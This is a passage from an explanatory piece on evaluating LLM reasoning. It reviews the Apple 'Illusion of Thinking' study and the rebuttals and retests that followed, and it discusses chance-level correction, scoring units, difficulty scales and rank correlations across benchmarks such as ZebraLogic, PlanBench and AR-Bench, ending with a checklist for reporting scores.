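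Shojaee and colleagues also found that the reasoning models began to use fewer reasoning tokens as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they had plenty left. Putting a solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Unsolvable puzzles and long answers

Lawsen (2025) replied to the Apple paper within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The most damaging objection was that the Apple researchers had tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, although no solution exists for more than five pairs with that boat. A model that correctly recognised this would have scored zero.

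Lawsen also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi answers would not fit within the output limit. A move takes about ten tokens, so the move list for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 available. But 12 disks need only about 41,000 tokens, and eight disks about 2,600. An earlier version of the reply put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models rewrite the whole list after every move. Lawsen withdrew that assumption after readers pointed out that it was wrong. The corrected version argues that models stop before they reach the output limit, and cites an answer that left out the remaining moves with the explanation that this would keep it short.

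Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen concedes that there were too few trials for firm statistics. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory.

In a revised version of the study, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi results for more than 12 disks and the River Crossing results for six or more pairs. They say River Crossing changes considerably at that size because it needs a larger boat, but they do not state that the removed puzzles were unsolvable. They stand by their main conclusion because the remaining failures happened early. In Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, the first illegal move typically came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves. In River Crossing, models failed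 with only three pairs, which need 11 moves, and one model typically went wrong at move 4.

That answer is convincing on the output limit, because a model that makes an illegal move after 100 moves has not run out of space. It is weaker evidence of a barrier, since a small, constant error rate would produce the same sudden drop. The table shows the chance of completing the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake if a model gets each move right 99% of the time.

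| Disks | Moves | Approximate length of the answer | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 tokens | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 630 tokens | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 tokens | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 tokens | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 tokens | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 tokens | 0.003% |

This imaginary model has the same error rate per move at every puzzle size, yet its accuracy collapses at about eight disks. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to predict where models will fail, and *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes sharp failures in the Tower of Hanoi to accumulated errors. A constant error rate does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten, or why a model would use fewer reasoning tokens.

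The two sides' experiments agree more than the titles suggest. Lawsen's models could write the method for the Tower of Hanoi, and Apple's models did no better when the prompt contained it. Both results indicate that the models knew the method but made mistakes carrying it out. Apple's similar result for Checker Jumping is weaker evidence of this, because the method in that prompt is a blind search that tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. Following it could take far more steps than the solution.

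PlanBench and Apple both test models on Blocks World, but their puzzles are quite different. DeepSeek-R1 reportedly solved 99.1% of PlanBench's problems, which have three to five blocks, but only 44.1% of attempts at Apple's four-block puzzle. PlanBench's table has room for any number of stacks, while Apple's has three fixed positions. In Apple's example, B starts on A and D on C, and the goal is a single stack in the first position with D at the bottom, then B, C and A. On an open table, four moves are enough: D to the table, B onto D, C onto B, A onto C. With three fixed positions, A and B have to leave the first position before D can go there, and the shortest solution takes seven moves. Lawsen adds that Apple's prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is harder to find, although the simulator accepted any valid one.

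Apple's 25 samples for each size also differ from 25 PlanBench instances, which are separate problems. There is only one standard Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, so Apple's samples at that size are repeated attempts at the same puzzle. The researchers excluded some attempts because the answers were not in the required format.

### Retests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues reran the two most disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. This supports Apple against the objection about output limits. It doesn't rule out a constant error rate, since one mistake still made the whole attempt fail. When two copies of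 the model took turns, they did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth.

The River Crossing results were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which takes almost 200 crossings. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs, with a three-seat boat. Four seats make the puzzle easier because the boat can carry two complete pairs. One pair can bring the others across one by one, and since nobody leaves their own agent, the safety rule never matters. With three seats, the solver has to split pairs up and check the rule at every step.

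Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with puzzles that use two-seat boats, including the three-pair puzzle that Shojaee and colleagues cite as evidence of early failure. That failure, at least, was specific to the models they tested.

Other researchers have designed their tests to avoid the original objections. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, and stops at eight disks, the size at which Apple reported an almost complete collapse. *LEAD* (2026) puts the best strategy in the prompt, then compares one long answer with separate requests for each move. For each error, it records whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right move but got the resulting position wrong.

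Apple's finding that the reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes in long, exact sequences has held up, but the idea of a fundamental barrier has not. GPT-5 has since written a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift-scheduling problem, which is longer than the solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning tokens grew in proportion to plan length in Blocksworld, so the decline in effort that Apple reported is not a general feature of reasoning models. Apple's study did not test people, but an article in Communications of the ACM that welcomed it as a knockout blow conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

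### Chance levels and units

A comparison between benchmarks has to start with the score that random guessing would get. Guessing would score 20% on AR-Bench's detective cases, which have five suspects, and 0.02% (1 in 5,040) on its number game. In planning it would score close to zero, because a random sequence of moves will almost never both be legal and reach the goal.

A model that filled in every ZebraLogic grid at random, using each value once, would solve about 6.5% of the Small puzzles and 2.1% of the whole set. Nearly all the puzzles it solved would have two houses. The weakest model in Lin and colleagues' main table, Phi-3.5-4B, scored 6.4% overall, so about a third of its score could have come from guessing.

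One way to correct for guessing is to calculate how far a score has moved from chance towards 100%:

(score − chance) / (100% − chance)

With a correction for guessing, GPT-4o's 54% in the detective cases becomes (54 − 20) / 80 = 42.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B's 31% becomes 13.75%. The correction assumes that a model either solves a case or guesses at random among all five suspects. A model that has ruled out three of them would guess right half the time, so the corrected figures are only approximate.

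Scores in different units are not comparable. GPT-4o scored 54, 63 and 35 on AR-Bench's three tasks. The 54 and the 35 are percentages of problems solved, but the 63 measures text overlap, so averaging the three would be meaningless. A process score of 50% does not mean that a problem is half solved, and an ARC-AGI-3 score depends on efficiency as well as success.

### No common scale of difficulty

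Plan length, search space and the number of rounds measure different things. The eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves, but its disks can be arranged in only 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 ways. A ZebraLogic puzzle with four houses and three attributes has a larger search space, with 13,824 possible grids. Yet the models Apple tested mostly failed on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, while o1 solved 92% of the ZebraLogic group that includes the four-house puzzle.

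Plan length is also a poor scale for comparing difficulty across puzzles. In tests at Apple by Shojaee and colleagues, models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed around 100 moves but consistently failed on River Crossing puzzles that needed about ten. The researchers suspect that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing, and they use size only to compare results within one type of puzzle. Lawsen points out that the Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but hardly any decisions, because a simple rule determines each move.

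Allowing more rounds in an interactive task can make it easier. A player of AR-Bench's number game needs about six guesses, so a limit of 25 leaves room for mistakes, and a limit of six would be harder. In planning, by contrast, a longer solution gives the model more chances to go wrong.

*BeyondBench* (2025), a set of generated reasoning problems, tries to put different tasks on one scale by mathematically converting their measures of difficulty. Without this conversion, the Tower of Hanoi and Sudoku couldn't be plotted on the same graph, because the Tower of Hanoi's solution doubles in length with each added disk, while Sudoku's difficulty depends on the number of empty cells. The conversion doesn't establish that a given Sudoku is as hard as a Tower of Hanoi with a given number of disks. Even puzzles of the same type and similar size can differ in difficulty, since o3-mini did much worse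 on Bruun and Smart's zebra puzzles than on ZebraLogic puzzles of similar size.

### Do benchmarks rank models in the same order?

Lin and colleagues observe that models rank in a similar order on ZebraLogic, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and LiveCodeBench (a programming test). They infer that logical reasoning is highly correlated with other kinds of reasoning, but don't calculate a correlation.

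Published scores allow a similar check between ZebraLogic and PlanBench, which both test passive reasoning. Seven models appear in both Lin and colleagues' main results and Valmeekam and colleagues' 2024 results.

| Model | ZebraLogic | PlanBench Blocksworld, no example |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 71.4% | 97.8% |
| o1-mini | 59.7% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.6% | 62.6% |
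| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 8.8% |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Here it is 0.89, which supports Lin and colleagues' observation. But seven models is a very small sample, and the two studies probably used different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which can be very different on the two tests. The four models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Gemini 1.5 Pro are within six points of each other on ZebraLogic, but their PlanBench scores range from 23.8% to 62.6%.

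The same calculation gives less consistent correlations for AR-Bench. Across the eight models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the rank correlation is 0.84 between the situation puzzles and the number game, 0.42 between the detective cases and the number game, and only 0.12 between the detective cases and the situation puzzles. With eight models, a correlation below about 0.74 could easily be due to chance. There is therefore little evidence that AR-Bench's three tasks measure a single ability to ask questions.

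High correlations are also easy to get when the models differ greatly in general ability. Almost any difficult test will put models ranging from a small downloadable one to o1 in a similar order. Paquin and Jain's correlation of 0.965 between technical and non-technical subjects in MMLU, across 1,000 models, is probably an example.

The link between mathematics and puzzle scores can disappear when the models are more alike. Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, giving both the same total number of tokens and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Both did about equally well on MATH-500, a selection from MATH, but the reasoning models were clearly ahead on medium-sized puzzles. Training on zebra puzzles can also weaken the link, because it may greatly improve a model's ZebraLogic score while hardly changing its mathematics score.

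### Giving one model the problem in two forms

A model may score 90% on ZebraLogic and 50% on AR-Bench without being weak at asking questions, because the tests also differ in content, chance level and marking. A better comparison gives the same model the same problem twice, once with all the information and once with some of it missing.

AR-Bench's murder cases would suit this. In the complete version, the prompt would contain all five suspects' accounts, and in the other version the model would have to question the suspects. The model would start each version in a new conversation, with no memory of the other, and have the same total number of tokens. Both versions would ask for the murderer's name, so the unit and the chance level would be identical. Each case then has one of four results:

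| | Right with all the information | Wrong with all the information |
|---|---|---|
| Right after asking | The model can handle both versions | Probably a lucky guess, or the full accounts confused the model |
| Wrong after asking | The model probably failed to obtain or use the missing facts | The model may be unable to judge the evidence, so the case says little about its questions |

The bottom left cell is the relevant one for active reasoning. With five suspects, some right answers will be lucky guesses, so testers should run each case several times.

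A third run can show whether the model asked poor questions or reasoned poorly about the replies. In the number game that GPT-4o lost, the replies to its first five guesses left 1058 as the only possible code. A tester could put those guesses and replies in a single prompt and ask for the code. If GPT-4o answered 1058, that would suggest it lost because it failed to keep track during the game. Any other answer would point to a failure of deduction, which better questions would not have fixed.

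Existing studies come close to this design. QuestBench restores the missing fact to check whether a model can solve the underlying problem, and GuessBench has a passive version of its image task. The main difficulty is making the complete and interactive versions equivalent. In a detective task, the complete version is harder in one respect because five full accounts contain many irrelevant details that a good detective would never ask about. Errors by the answerer make the interactive version harder, and they shouldn't count against the tested model.

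### What a report of a score should state

- The exact version of the model and its reasoning setting.
- The number and size of the instances, how the testers chose them, and how many they excluded and why.
- The full prompt, including any solved examples.
- The number of attempts per instance and how the testers chose among the answers.
- The token limit and how many answers reached it.
- Any solver, program or other model that helped, with the model's score without that help.
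- What the score measures, who or what marked the answers, and how many answers the marking program couldn't read.
- The score that guessing would achieve, the margin of error and, if possible, the result for each instance.
- For interactive tasks, the number of rounds, the identity of the answerer and how often its replies are wrong.
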